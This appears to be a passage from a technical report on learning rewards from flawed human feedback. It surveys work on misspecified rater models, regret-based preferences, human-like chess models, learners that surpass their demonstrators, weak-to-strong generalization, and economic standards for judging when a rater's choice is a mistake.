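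Small errors in the recorded behaviour can also distort the inferred reward. With β = 1, a person who values A above B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and one who values B above A by 0.01 picks A 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate proved that if behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, there are always very different rewards that produce nearly the same behaviour, even when all rewards must have the same overall size.

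### Why the two sets of results differ

Hong and colleagues proved a limit on the harm from the same two biases, wrong discount rates and false beliefs about actions. The proofs don't contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions.

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of parameters fits the data best. In the walker's case, many sets fit equally well, because adding 182 to one leg and subtracting 200 from the other leaves the fit unchanged. As a result, c is 0 and the bound (2/c)·D is infinite. Neither theory gives a guarantee in this example.

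The distortion also depends on how large the rewards can be. Hong and colleagues cap their size, whereas Skalse and Abate by default allow any value for any step. If each leg had to be worth between -10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate would change the value of the detour by at most 0.1. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward can remove the bad cases. For example, if only one step in the task carries a reward, a wrong discount rate need not change the best policies. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

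Skalse and Abate also ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward, so one bad case defeats it. A learner that prefers simple rewards would be unlikely to choose 182 and −200. Skalse and Abate accept this, and show how to limit the analysis to likely rewards. But they object that real problems rarely have a unique best fit, and that Hong and colleagues never establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. The objection is strongest for large reward models, because a neural network with billions of weights has many settings that give identical scores, so c is 0 for the weights themselves.

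### Whether people judge outcomes or decisions

A model of the human can also be wrong when nobody has made a mistake. When raters compare short clips of behaviour, learners usually assume that they add up the rewards earned within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret instead, which here means the value lost during the clip compared with the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, it is

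regret = V*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the value of acting as well as possible from that point on. Suppose every step costs 1 and a clip starts five steps from the goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that 98% of raters will choose the first.

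Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people who had learned a delivery game. Compared with the summed-reward model, the regret model predicted these people's choices better and produced rewards that led to better behaviour. Knox and colleagues also proved that the summed-reward model can leave the goal undetermined. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change how clips of equal length compare. But it changes the reward for each step from -1 to 1, so the best policy is to wander about and never reach the goal.

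A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examines what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes that they add up rewards. The learner then finds the "optimal advantage" instead of the reward. An action's optimal advantage is how far it falls short of the best one available, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest. If the learner finds it exactly, the mistake is harmless because the same policies remain best.

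The learner only approximates the advantage function, so the best action may score slightly above or below 0. If the agent can walk in a circle and end with a positive total, it will never finish the task, but if every circle has a negative total, it will always finish, even when carrying on would be better. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned advantage as a reward with taking the action that has the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those, whether the highest-scoring circle had a positive or negative total predicted which would do better. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with no further reward, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

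They conclude that the wrong assumption often adds an arbitrary bias for or against finishing but is not ruinous on average, which may explain why it has worked so well. An auditor who found such a bias in a learned reward might wrongly blame the raters. The difference between the two accounts matters more in long conversations or tasks with many steps than when raters compare single chatbot answers, where both accounts lead to the same training procedure.

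### Training people to fit the model

Another way to close the gap is to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a similar delivery game. The researchers taught all participants what each object and type of ground was worth, so they could check the reward learned from the comparisons against the true one.

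In one experiment, some people saw each clip's total reward while comparing clips, others saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Both displays shifted people's choices towards the measure shown (p < 0.01), but a real project could not compute these figures without already knowing the reward. A more practical experiment taught people to work out one of the two measures themselves, with ten people in each group, and their choices again shifted towards the measure they had learned (p < 0.01). A second set of people trained in one game and then compared clips in another. Training on total reward still shifted their choices, but training on regret, which people found harder to apply, did not.

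Changing only the question had less effect. With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices slightly towards summed reward (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. In a version of the game with random jumps, a question meant to shift choices towards one measure shifted them significantly towards a different one.

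This kind of training can remove the mismatch between how raters choose and how the learner interprets their choices, but it does not correct the raters' beliefs. A rater who thinks a wrong answer is right will faithfully apply the rule to that false belief.

Training raters to add up rewards can also hide what they know. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward within the clip, so a rater trained this way should prefer it. The labels would then fit the learner's model better, but they would no longer show that the rater saw the crash coming.

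Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all their training led to better learned rewards, but their results include an exception. When people were trained to use summed reward and made their comparisons in the same game, their choices fitted the summed-reward model much more closely than the control group's did, yet the rewards learned from those choices did worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to determine the reward. An auditor can copy their design and have an untrained group compare the same pairs to see which verdicts the training changed. Reference judgements on those pairs can then show whether the changes were improvements.

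## When learners copy their demonstrators' mistakes and when they surpass them

A learner with no model of human error may repeat its demonstrators' mistakes or end up better than any of them, depending largely on how the mistakes are distributed. Independent errors tend to cancel out, but the learner picks up mistakes that people share or make whenever a certain situation comes up. Chess is a convenient place to test this because websites record huge numbers of human games and a strong chess program can evaluate every move.

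### Blunders that a model can predict

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine neural networks that predict a person's next chess move. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band on the website Lichess, where the average rating is about 1525. The bands ran from 1100 to 1900. The networks predicted the move played 46–53% of the time, compared with 33–41% for the conventional engine Stockfish and 46% for the best version of Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Each Maia network was most accurate for players near the level it had learned from. Weaker players therefore have characteristic moves and don't just play good moves with noise added.

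Maia predicted big mistakes less accurately than good moves, but still more accurately than Leela did. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained separate networks to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, the best network was right 71.7% of the time. For positions that many players had faced, another network predicted whether more than 10% of those players had blundered, with 76.9% accuracy. Grouping the players probably removes some of the chance in individual mistakes and leaves the part that comes from the position.

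Maia's successors predict human moves even better than the original. *Maia-2* (2024) improved most clearly at predicting errors and blunders. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3 on games from January 2023 to July 2025, and it predicts 57.1% of moves on a test set where the original predicts 51.6%. Maia also reproduces specific human habits. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked in Maia's play for biases that chess writers had documented in people and found most of them, including a liking for captures and checks, but not the reluctance to move pieces backwards.

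All the Maia models trained without moves made with under 30 seconds left, because those moves are noisier. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept these moves and gave their model the clock. In positions where players were almost out of time, people blundered on 11.6% of moves and the model on 11.4%, compared with 9.5% for a version without the clock. Some of the apparent noise under time pressure is therefore predictable from the clock. Dziwniel and Lu also gave the model a comfortable clock in the same positions, an experiment nobody could run on the original players. Its blunder rate fell only to 9.0%, so by the model's estimate most of these blunders would have happened anyway. An auditor who has records of how long raters spent on each item could try the same thing with preference labels.

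### Five players and a vote

Suppose five players each choose between a good move and a bad one, and each is right in 80% of positions. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right in 94% of positions. If they all learned from the same faulty book and make mistakes in the same 20% of positions, the vote is right in only 80%, the same as each player.

Majority voting can also increase errors. Suppose a position contains a trap that catches any given player 70% of the time. Each player escapes it 30% of the time, but a majority of five escapes only 16% of the time, and a majority of a hundred almost never does. This happens even if the players' errors are completely independent, because they share a tendency to fall for the trap. Independent errors cancel only when the right choice is also the most common one. Of the 100 raters, 70 preferred the confident wrong answer, so a policy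 that always picks the answer with the higher learned reward would be wrong every time on that question, although 30 of the raters were right.

### Models that beat the players they learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on 2023 Lichess games, limiting each model's data to players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The data included moves and results but no ratings or judgements of quality. The models' playing strength depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how a model chooses among probable moves. At temperature 1, a model plays each move about as often as it predicts people would, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable one. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500.

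Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. A model that perfectly imitates a group averages its members' choices, and they proved that at temperature 1 such a model cannot do better than the best member. Lowering the temperature replaces the average with the group's most popular move. They proved that this can beat the best player when a single player errs purely at random, and also when several players are each expert in one area and play randomly elsewhere. For the model trained on players rated below 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average and by more than 5 points in some positions, as expected if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

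The model trained on players below 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players were too alike, because they found that people's choices in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. In their account, a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player with noise added, but a 1500-rated player is not a noisy 2000-rated one. This is plausible, though three models are weak evidence for it. The measure also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique, and it cannot distinguish agreement on a shared error from agreement on the right move.

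*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) controlled the demonstrators' errors directly by simulating experts in a world of fictional facts. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest, yet a small language model trained on the writings of 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers varied so much that the right answer was still the most common. This result does not carry over to raters who compare two answers, because all the raters who make a mistake choose the same wrong answer.

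Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote is not always enough. Their models could still do well if experts wrote mostly about what they knew. Similarly, raters could be allowed to skip questions they don't know how to answer. If 45 of the 70 raters who chose the wrong answer had skipped the question, the right answer would have won by 30 votes to 25. But raters who are confident in a false belief have no reason to skip.

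### Learning from ranked failures

A learner can perform better if it knows how the demonstrations rank. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduces T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The method looks for a reward that explains the ranking, whereas ordinary IRL looks for one that makes the demonstrations, flaws included, look nearly optimal. T-REX adds up the learned reward over a short excerpt from each of two demonstrations and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to make the excerpt from the better demonstration score higher. A new policy then trains on that reward.

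In the main tests, T-REX learned from demonstrations by partly trained game-playing agents, ranked by their true scores. It beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. When the demonstrations came from human beginners, T-REX beat the best one in three of five games.

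T-REX also tolerated mistakes in the ranking. On a simulated hopping robot, it coped with up to about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. When crowdworkers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, the majority judgement was right for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. However, the errors in the robot test were random swaps. If raters consistently favoured a flashy but useless style of play, the learner would pick up that style from the ranking.

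T-REX relies on the assumption that whatever separates the worst demonstration from the best will also separate the best from something better. In Pong this assumption failed even with a correct ranking, and the learned reward was higher for long games with no clear winner. A flaw that appears equally in every demonstration does not affect the ranking, so T-REX cannot learn from the ranking that it is a flaw. Brown and colleagues also tried ranking demonstrations by when the demonstrator produced them, which worked fairly well but depends on the demonstrator improving with practice.

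Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for human rankings. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. It then makes the copy worse by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones, and ranks runs with less noise higher. T-REX learns a reward from that ranking. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including a simulated running robot, where it scored 973 against 188. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

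They also give a condition that guarantees an improvement. If the learned reward is wrong by at most e in any situation, and γ is the discount rate, the demonstrator must fall short of the best possible total by more than

2e / (1 − γ)

plus an allowance for how differently the trained policy and the best policy behave. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the first term alone is 2. Beating a poor demonstrator is therefore easier to guarantee than beating a good one, and in either case the reward has to be close to correct already.

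D-REX assumes that more noise makes behaviour worse. This held in the tests, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) cautions that it may not hold in more complex domains. The assumption is particularly doubtful when the demonstrator has a bad habit, such as Alice's habit of setting out for the vegetarian cafe and ending up in the doughnut shop. A noiseless copy of Alice goes to the doughnut shop every day, while a copy that takes random turns gets there less often. D-REX would rank the noiseless walks highest and learn that doughnut shops are good, even though a random turn at the shop door might have been the only thing that got her to the cafe. The noise reveals what the demonstrator does consistently, including systematic errors. With T-REX, Alice could rank lunch at the cafe above lunch at the doughnut shop, provided she had reached the cafe at least once.

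### Weak supervisors and strong students

Large language models bring something to training that a new chess network does not, which is knowledge from pretraining, the initial stage in which they learn to predict huge amounts of text. A model may therefore know that a label is wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, tested whether such a model would copy the label anyway. They trained a small model on correct labels, used its imperfect predictions to train a larger one, and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. They reported the share of the gap that the student recovered:

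(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here each term is a score, and the ceiling is the large model's score when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it on standard language tasks.

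Accuracy does not show how many of the supervisor's errors the student copied, so Burns and colleagues also measured how often the two agreed, including on questions the supervisor got wrong. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the student gives the same wrong answer on 8 of them. If the ceiling model, which was trained on correct answers, also gets 5 of those 8 wrong, those 5 may just be hard, and only the other 3 errors clearly come from the supervision. An auditor who counts copied errors therefore also needs to compare the student's errors with a ceiling model's.

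To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a "confidence loss", which rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With this change, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on the language tasks. The method helps when the student's initial prediction is right, but if the student makes the same error as the supervisor, the loss increases its confidence in that error.

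Results were much weaker for reward modelling, the task closest to this report's subject. Students trained on a weak model's preference labels stayed far below the ceiling, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to models that surpass people. They also warned that small models may err differently from humans. Because a language model is trained on so much human writing, it may imitate human mistakes more readily than a smaller model's quirks. Their experiments could therefore understate how much human error a student would copy.

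The models in that study are now several generations old, and later work has concentrated on which of the supervisor's errors the student inherits. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) summarises the theory to date as saying that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if the student had an unavoidable error of 2 and the supervisor's error had two parts, of sizes 1 and 4, with the student able to represent only the smaller part in the first case and only the larger part in the second.

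This suggests that training a reward model will mostly remove the effect of a rater's bad mood, because nothing in the text of an answer indicates it, but will preserve the rater's bias toward a confident tone, which a language model can easily detect in the text. Li and Cai's proofs cover students whose predictions change in proportion to their labels. The predictions of a fully retrained language model don't, so the proofs apply to reward models only by analogy.

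Li and Cai also show that comparing supervisors reveals how their errors differ but not the error they share. They constructed two cases with the same unlabelled data and the same supervisors' predictions, but a given supervisor's student outperforms it in one case and does worse than it in the other. Without some correct labels, no method can tell the two cases apart better than chance. A small number of correct labels can be enough, since they only have to settle the questions that the supervisors leave open.

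### Where a model's bias comes from

A chatbot that makes exactly the same mistakes as its raters may not have learned them from the raters. People also wrote most of its pretraining text, and it may have absorbed the same mistakes from there.

Researchers have disagreed about whether pretraining or later tuning contributes more to a model's biases. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) reported cognitive biases in models trained to follow instructions and suggested that similar questions and answers in the instruction and feedback data might be responsible, but did not establish the origin. A higher bias score after tuning does not show that tuning created the bias, because tuning may only bring out a tendency that was already there. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the two sources by cross-tuning, which trains different pretrained models on each other's instruction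 data. If the bias comes from the instruction data, models that share the data should show similar biases. If it comes from pretraining, each model should keep its own pattern whichever data it trains on. The paper concludes that pretraining is the main source and that later tuning modifies the result.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder reached a different answer for two other biases in a 2025 *PNAS* paper. Chatbots were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing in moral dilemmas, and tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. By comparing models with and without fine-tuning, they traced both biases to the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. The two papers are compatible because different biases can have different origins, so an auditor has to check each one separately.

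The basic check is to run the same test on the model before and after feedback training. Suppose a chatbot gives confident wrong answers to 60% of a set of hard questions after feedback training. If the figure was already 55% before, correcting the raters' labels would change little. If it was 20%, the feedback probably caused the increase. The comparison should also include the model after it has learned to follow instructions from written examples but before feedback training, because otherwise habits it learned from the people who wrote the examples may be blamed on the raters.

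An auditor needs to check the reward model separately, because the language model it starts from may have been biased toward confident answers before training on any labels. The auditor can train a second copy from the same starting point on labels in which equally correct confident and hesitant answers win equally often. If that copy still scores confident answers higher, the raters are not the only source of the bias.

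## By what standard a choice counts as a mistake

An auditor who traces a bias to the raters still has to show that it is a mistake. Raters who choose plain answers over hedged ones may be mistaking confidence for knowledge, or they may just like plain answers. Economists have the same difficulty when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. They traditionally measure welfare by people's choices, and behavioural welfare economics tries to keep a choice-based measure for people who choose inconsistently.

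### Choices that change with the frame

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) build a standard from choices alone, without a theory of why people make them. They separate the options from the conditions under which a person chooses, which other economists call frames. One such condition is which option is the default. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame.

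Suppose a labelling tool preselects one of two answers, and the rater clicks only to switch. Carla ends up with answer A whichever answer the tool preselects, so the standard ranks A above B for her. Dev always keeps the preselected answer, so his choices conflict and the standard gives no ranking. An auditor who applied it would leave out his choices instead of guessing what he wants. Bernheim and Rangel accept such gaps because they want a standard that never overrules a choice.

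One way to tell a frame from a feature of the options is to ask what would change if someone else made the decision. A red car is still red when another person picks it, so colour is a feature of the car. A preselected box matters only to the person at the screen, so it is a frame. By this test, a confident tone is a feature of the answer, because the user who reads the answer gets the tone too. If the 70 raters who preferred the confident wrong answer would prefer it in every frame, the standard ranks that answer higher for them.

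Mistakes are harder to identify when a person's choice depends on when she makes it. Beth orders fruit a day ahead but takes cake at the counter. Some people would discard the choice of cake because they think temptation distorts it, while others would discard the order for fruit because they think people appreciate a pleasure properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choices alone cannot settle this dispute, so they treat the time of choice as a frame and leave cake and fruit unranked.

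In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) summarise the grounds on which an analyst may discard a choice as suspect: the conditions impaired the person's ability to take in information, process it, or act on a decision. An auditor could use these grounds to discard a vote that a rater cast four seconds after opening two long answers, but not to discard a careful vote just because the auditor disagrees with it.

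### People whose choices do not change

A labelling project rarely shows the same rater the same pair in two frames. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what an observer can learn when each person chooses only once. In its example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data, and 40% of customers allow it when they have to opt in, compared with 65% when they have to opt out.

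Goldin and Reck assume that the company assigns customers to the two policies at random and that nobody rejects an option because it is the default. Under these assumptions, the 40% who opt in would share their data under either policy, and the 35% who opt out would refuse under either, since both groups chose against the default. The remaining 25% go along with the default. Among the 75% who choose consistently, 40/75, or about 53%, share their data.

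The key assumption, called the consistency principle, is that people who choose the same option in every frame prefer that option. It doesn't establish what the other 25% prefer, so the proportion of all customers who prefer to share could be anywhere from 40% to 65%.

An experimenter can learn about people who follow the default by making the default easier to resist. Suppose that with a simpler form, 45% opt in under one policy and 50% opt out under the other, so 95% now choose consistently. The consistent group has grown by 20% of all customers, and only a quarter of those added (5% of all customers) want to share. An auditor could similarly give some raters more time and see which answer the newly consistent raters choose. This works only if the extra time changes how strongly the preselected box affects raters and not which answer they prefer.

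Goldin and Reck also applied their method to pension records from a large American firm. Only 49.1% of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to opt in, compared with 85.9% when the firm enrolled them by default. About 63% of employees were therefore consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those preferred to join. The share of the whole workforce that preferred to join depends on what the inconsistent employees wanted. It is about 75% if consistent and inconsistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay have the same preferences, and about 69% if people follow the default because they have little at stake.

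The consistency principle fails when people make the same mistake in every frame. An employee who gives too little weight to old age might refuse the pension under both policies, and would count as truly preferring not to save. Likewise, changing the preselected box would not reveal that raters trust a confident tone too much. The method can remove the effects of a labelling tool from the labels, but it treats any error raters make consistently as a preference.

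### Beliefs that an observer can show to be false

*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes mistakes as actions that people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin use one kind of mistake, a false belief, to work out what someone wants.

They imagine a woman who bets on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails and takes one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails, which costs her $2.50 on average. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and when she has seen no flips she takes the better bet. As long as she values money the same way whatever the coin does, her choices show that she thinks a run of heads makes tails "due".

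After three heads, the same woman chooses between two bets on the next toss. The first gives her four apples for heads and four oranges for tails. The second gives her five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She takes the first. An observer who assumed she knew that heads and tails were equally likely would struggle to explain why she chose less fruit. But she expects tails, so she thinks she is choosing four oranges over five apples, which means she likes oranges more. Her choice reveals this preference even though she is just as likely to get apples.

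An auditor can pay raters for correctly guessing which answer is right. Suppose 70 raters preferred answer A, which is wrong, and 65 of them also guessed that A was right. Those 65 hold a false belief, and their votes are compatible with wanting a correct answer. The other five knew or suspected that A was wrong and chose it anyway, perhaps for its clarity. Some of the 65 may also like A's tone, so the auditor should tell them which answer is correct and ask again which they prefer.

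Kőszegi and Rabin prefer to explain the woman's choices by false beliefs rather than by a taste for betting on tails after heads, because the false beliefs also predict what she will do in new situations. They concede that some explanation based on tastes can always fit the same choices, much as Armstrong and Mindermann proved for rewards and planners, but it would need a new taste for each new situation.

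### Tests that disagree

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) avoid the word "mistake" and instead call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the chooser's aims and a perfect ability to pursue them would choose differently. For example, a rater who skips a fact-check to save effort may be acting sensibly, but a reviewer with more resources could still improve the label.

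A choice can go wrong because the person misunderstands the options, fails to find the best one, or judges them by the wrong criteria. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove that someone's criteria are wrong. Someone who claims that people drink too many sugary drinks can show that these people overlook or underestimate the health risks. But if a person knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, there is no further fact to cite. Similarly, an auditor can show that raters did not know an answer was wrong, but cannot use facts to refute a rater who knew and liked it anyway.

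The team compared three tests for improvable choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people. A typical task offered $14 for certain or a 50% chance of $30. The amounts were balanced so that someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the safe option half the time, and people took it 74% of the time. The tests gave three different verdicts on this caution:

- Asking people to state the odds and payoffs gave no sign that caution was a mistake. Those who described the task correctly took the safe option 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who did not.
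- Looking for the same pattern in arithmetic tasks that involved no risk, and had a right answer, suggested that caution was a mistake.
- Asking people how confident they were suggested that the mistake was a lack of caution.

Bernheim and colleagues found problems with all three tests. Low confidence often meant only that people were unsure whether the gamble would pay off. The pattern in the arithmetic tasks mostly disappeared when people understood that no risk was involved. Checking people's understanding was the most trustworthy test, but it missed a substantial share of the wrong answers in those tasks. An auditor therefore has better grounds for discarding a label when the rater misread the question than when the rater felt unsure.

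### Whether there is a consistent chooser to recover

Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They object that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology, and that nobody has explained how such an agent would reason or why its preferences would be consistent.

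In one experiment, students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether the first price is too high or the second too low.

They also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. His counterpart SuperReasoner has the same tastes but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much the fruit would benefit his health, but unless some rule determines how to weigh the two, he may find that neither is better overall. He could then take whichever is displayed more prominently without any error of reasoning. If so, Joe's choice is not an error either, and Joe has no hidden preference to recover.

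This objection does not apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that customers who pay more than necessary for the same energy, because the tariffs are confusing, have probably made a mistake. Those tariffs can be ranked objectively, as can two answers when one is false. There may be no objective ranking when raters choose between a thorough answer and a short one. A reward model still has to score both, so it will produce a preference even if the raters had none. Infante and colleagues would allow this as "regularisation", meaning adjusting inconsistent data to fit a useful model, provided nobody claims to have discovered what people really wanted.

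One reply, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, not the reasoning that produced them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman also defends purification, but denies that well-being is the same as satisfying preferences, even well-informed ones. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence of what benefits a person. If he is right, a reward could match people's purified preferences exactly and still miss what is good for them.

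### What the rater was there to do

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a rater can have one of three roles, and that what counts as an error depends on the role.

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to review. An error is any verdict the designers would not have given, and they can overrule it. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT project here because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers also selected raters by agreement with their own labels, using 75% as a soft cut-off. A mistake that the designers share cannot be detected by this standard.

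In the evidence role, raters help establish a fact. If the question is whether a medicine's dose is right, a rater who approves the wrong dose has made an error, however many others agree. Coyne considers agreement between raters a suitable check here, but it fails if they share a false belief, so an auditor also needs an independent source. The fact may instead be what a community thinks, such as whether it finds the swearing in a song offensive. A rater with a minority opinion is then a valid part of the sample. But if the question is whether most people would be offended, that rater's answer can be wrong.

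In the authority role, a representative group of raters decides a question on the public's behalf, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. Their votes settle the question because they represent the public, so there is no separate correct answer to check the votes against. The process can still go wrong if the sample is unrepresentative or the raters misunderstand the question. Coyne adds that a ruling on harmfulness, for instance, must at least reflect a reasonable view of what harmfulness is.

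Projects often leave raters' role unclear. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not by whose standards. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why raters so often disagree, and recommends separate labels for separate qualities. The 70 raters, for example, could judge which answer is correct and, separately, which tone they prefer. A fact-check could then overrule their verdict on correctness without affecting the one on tone.

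### Who may overrule a preference

Correcting a rater's label changes what the system later gives its users, though it does not restrict the rater. If the raters were there to provide evidence about a fact, replacing a false verdict with a true one is ordinary quality control. Correction becomes paternalism when a developer replaces what people want with what the developer thinks they should want. Coyne gives developers considerable freedom over style, because the product is theirs, but favours a representative body for decisions that heavily affect the public. Coyne also warns against companies that claim to defer to raters while selecting those who agree with them, which can make the companies appear to share responsibility that they have kept.

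Bernheim and colleagues note that classical liberal principles require strong proof before anyone overrules a free choice, which makes it worse to call a sound choice a mistake than to miss a bad one. A developer who uses a language model to find biased votes, as Horter and colleagues did, should therefore measure how often it flags votes that a careful review would uphold.

A less intrusive way to identify mistakes is to give people the missing information and let them choose again. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this kind of self-correction by asking people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, having them choose between lotteries, and pointing out any conflicts. Many people revised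 their choices to fit the rules. This is better evidence of a mistake than an outsider's opinion, because the people had accepted the rules themselves.

A person's later endorsement of a choice doesn't always establish whether it was a mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. His own theory of rational choice rules out holding both preferences, but doesn't determine which to give up. After redescribing the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets, he reversed the second preference and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this reflection led to the only correct answer.

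Endorsement can also depend on a person's state when asked. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a study of long-term heroin addicts who put a price on a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who were craving when asked offered significantly more than those who were not, although the future situation was the same. An auditor who relies on endorsement should therefore ask on different days and present the arguments in different orders. If a rater rejects answer A each time after learning it is false, the original vote for it was very probably a mistake. If the rater's verdict on tone changes with the order of the arguments, the auditor should record it as unsettled.

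| Standard | Evidence it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict between frames (Bernheim and Rangel) | The same person's choices in several frames | Mistakes that people repeat in every frame |
| Preferences of consistent choosers (Goldin and Reck) | Random assignment to frames that pull everyone the same way | The same repeated mistakes, and the wishes of people who follow the frame |
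| False belief (Kőszegi and Rabin) | Bets or other choices where the person's aim is obvious | Mistakes that do not come from beliefs |
| Designers' judgement (Coyne) | Labels from the designers | Errors that the designers share |
| Independent fact (Coyne) | A check by an expert or a reliable source | Errors on questions that nobody can check |
| Public authority (Coyne) | A representative sample and a clear question | False beliefs that the public shares |
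| Later endorsement (Nielsen and Rehbeck) | A second choice, after the person has seen the conflict or the missing fact | Effects of the person's state and the order of the arguments |

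## Testing whether labels record stable preferences

A preference label usually records one click by one rater who is never asked again, so the dataset does not show whether the rater would have chosen differently an hour later. An auditor can test this by asking the same rater the same question again, which requires access to the raters but not to any trained model.

The 100 raters who split 70 to 30 in favour of the confident wrong answer may all have been unsure, each with a 70% chance of picking it. Or 70 of them may have firmly preferred the wrong answer and 30 the right one. A reward model scores the wrong answer 0.85 higher in both cases. The auditor can distinguish the two by showing everyone the same pair a week later. Firm raters will all repeat their choice, while unsure raters will repeat theirs only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the preferences are firm, the auditor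 should ask what the 30 know that the 70 do not.

### Four ways to ask again

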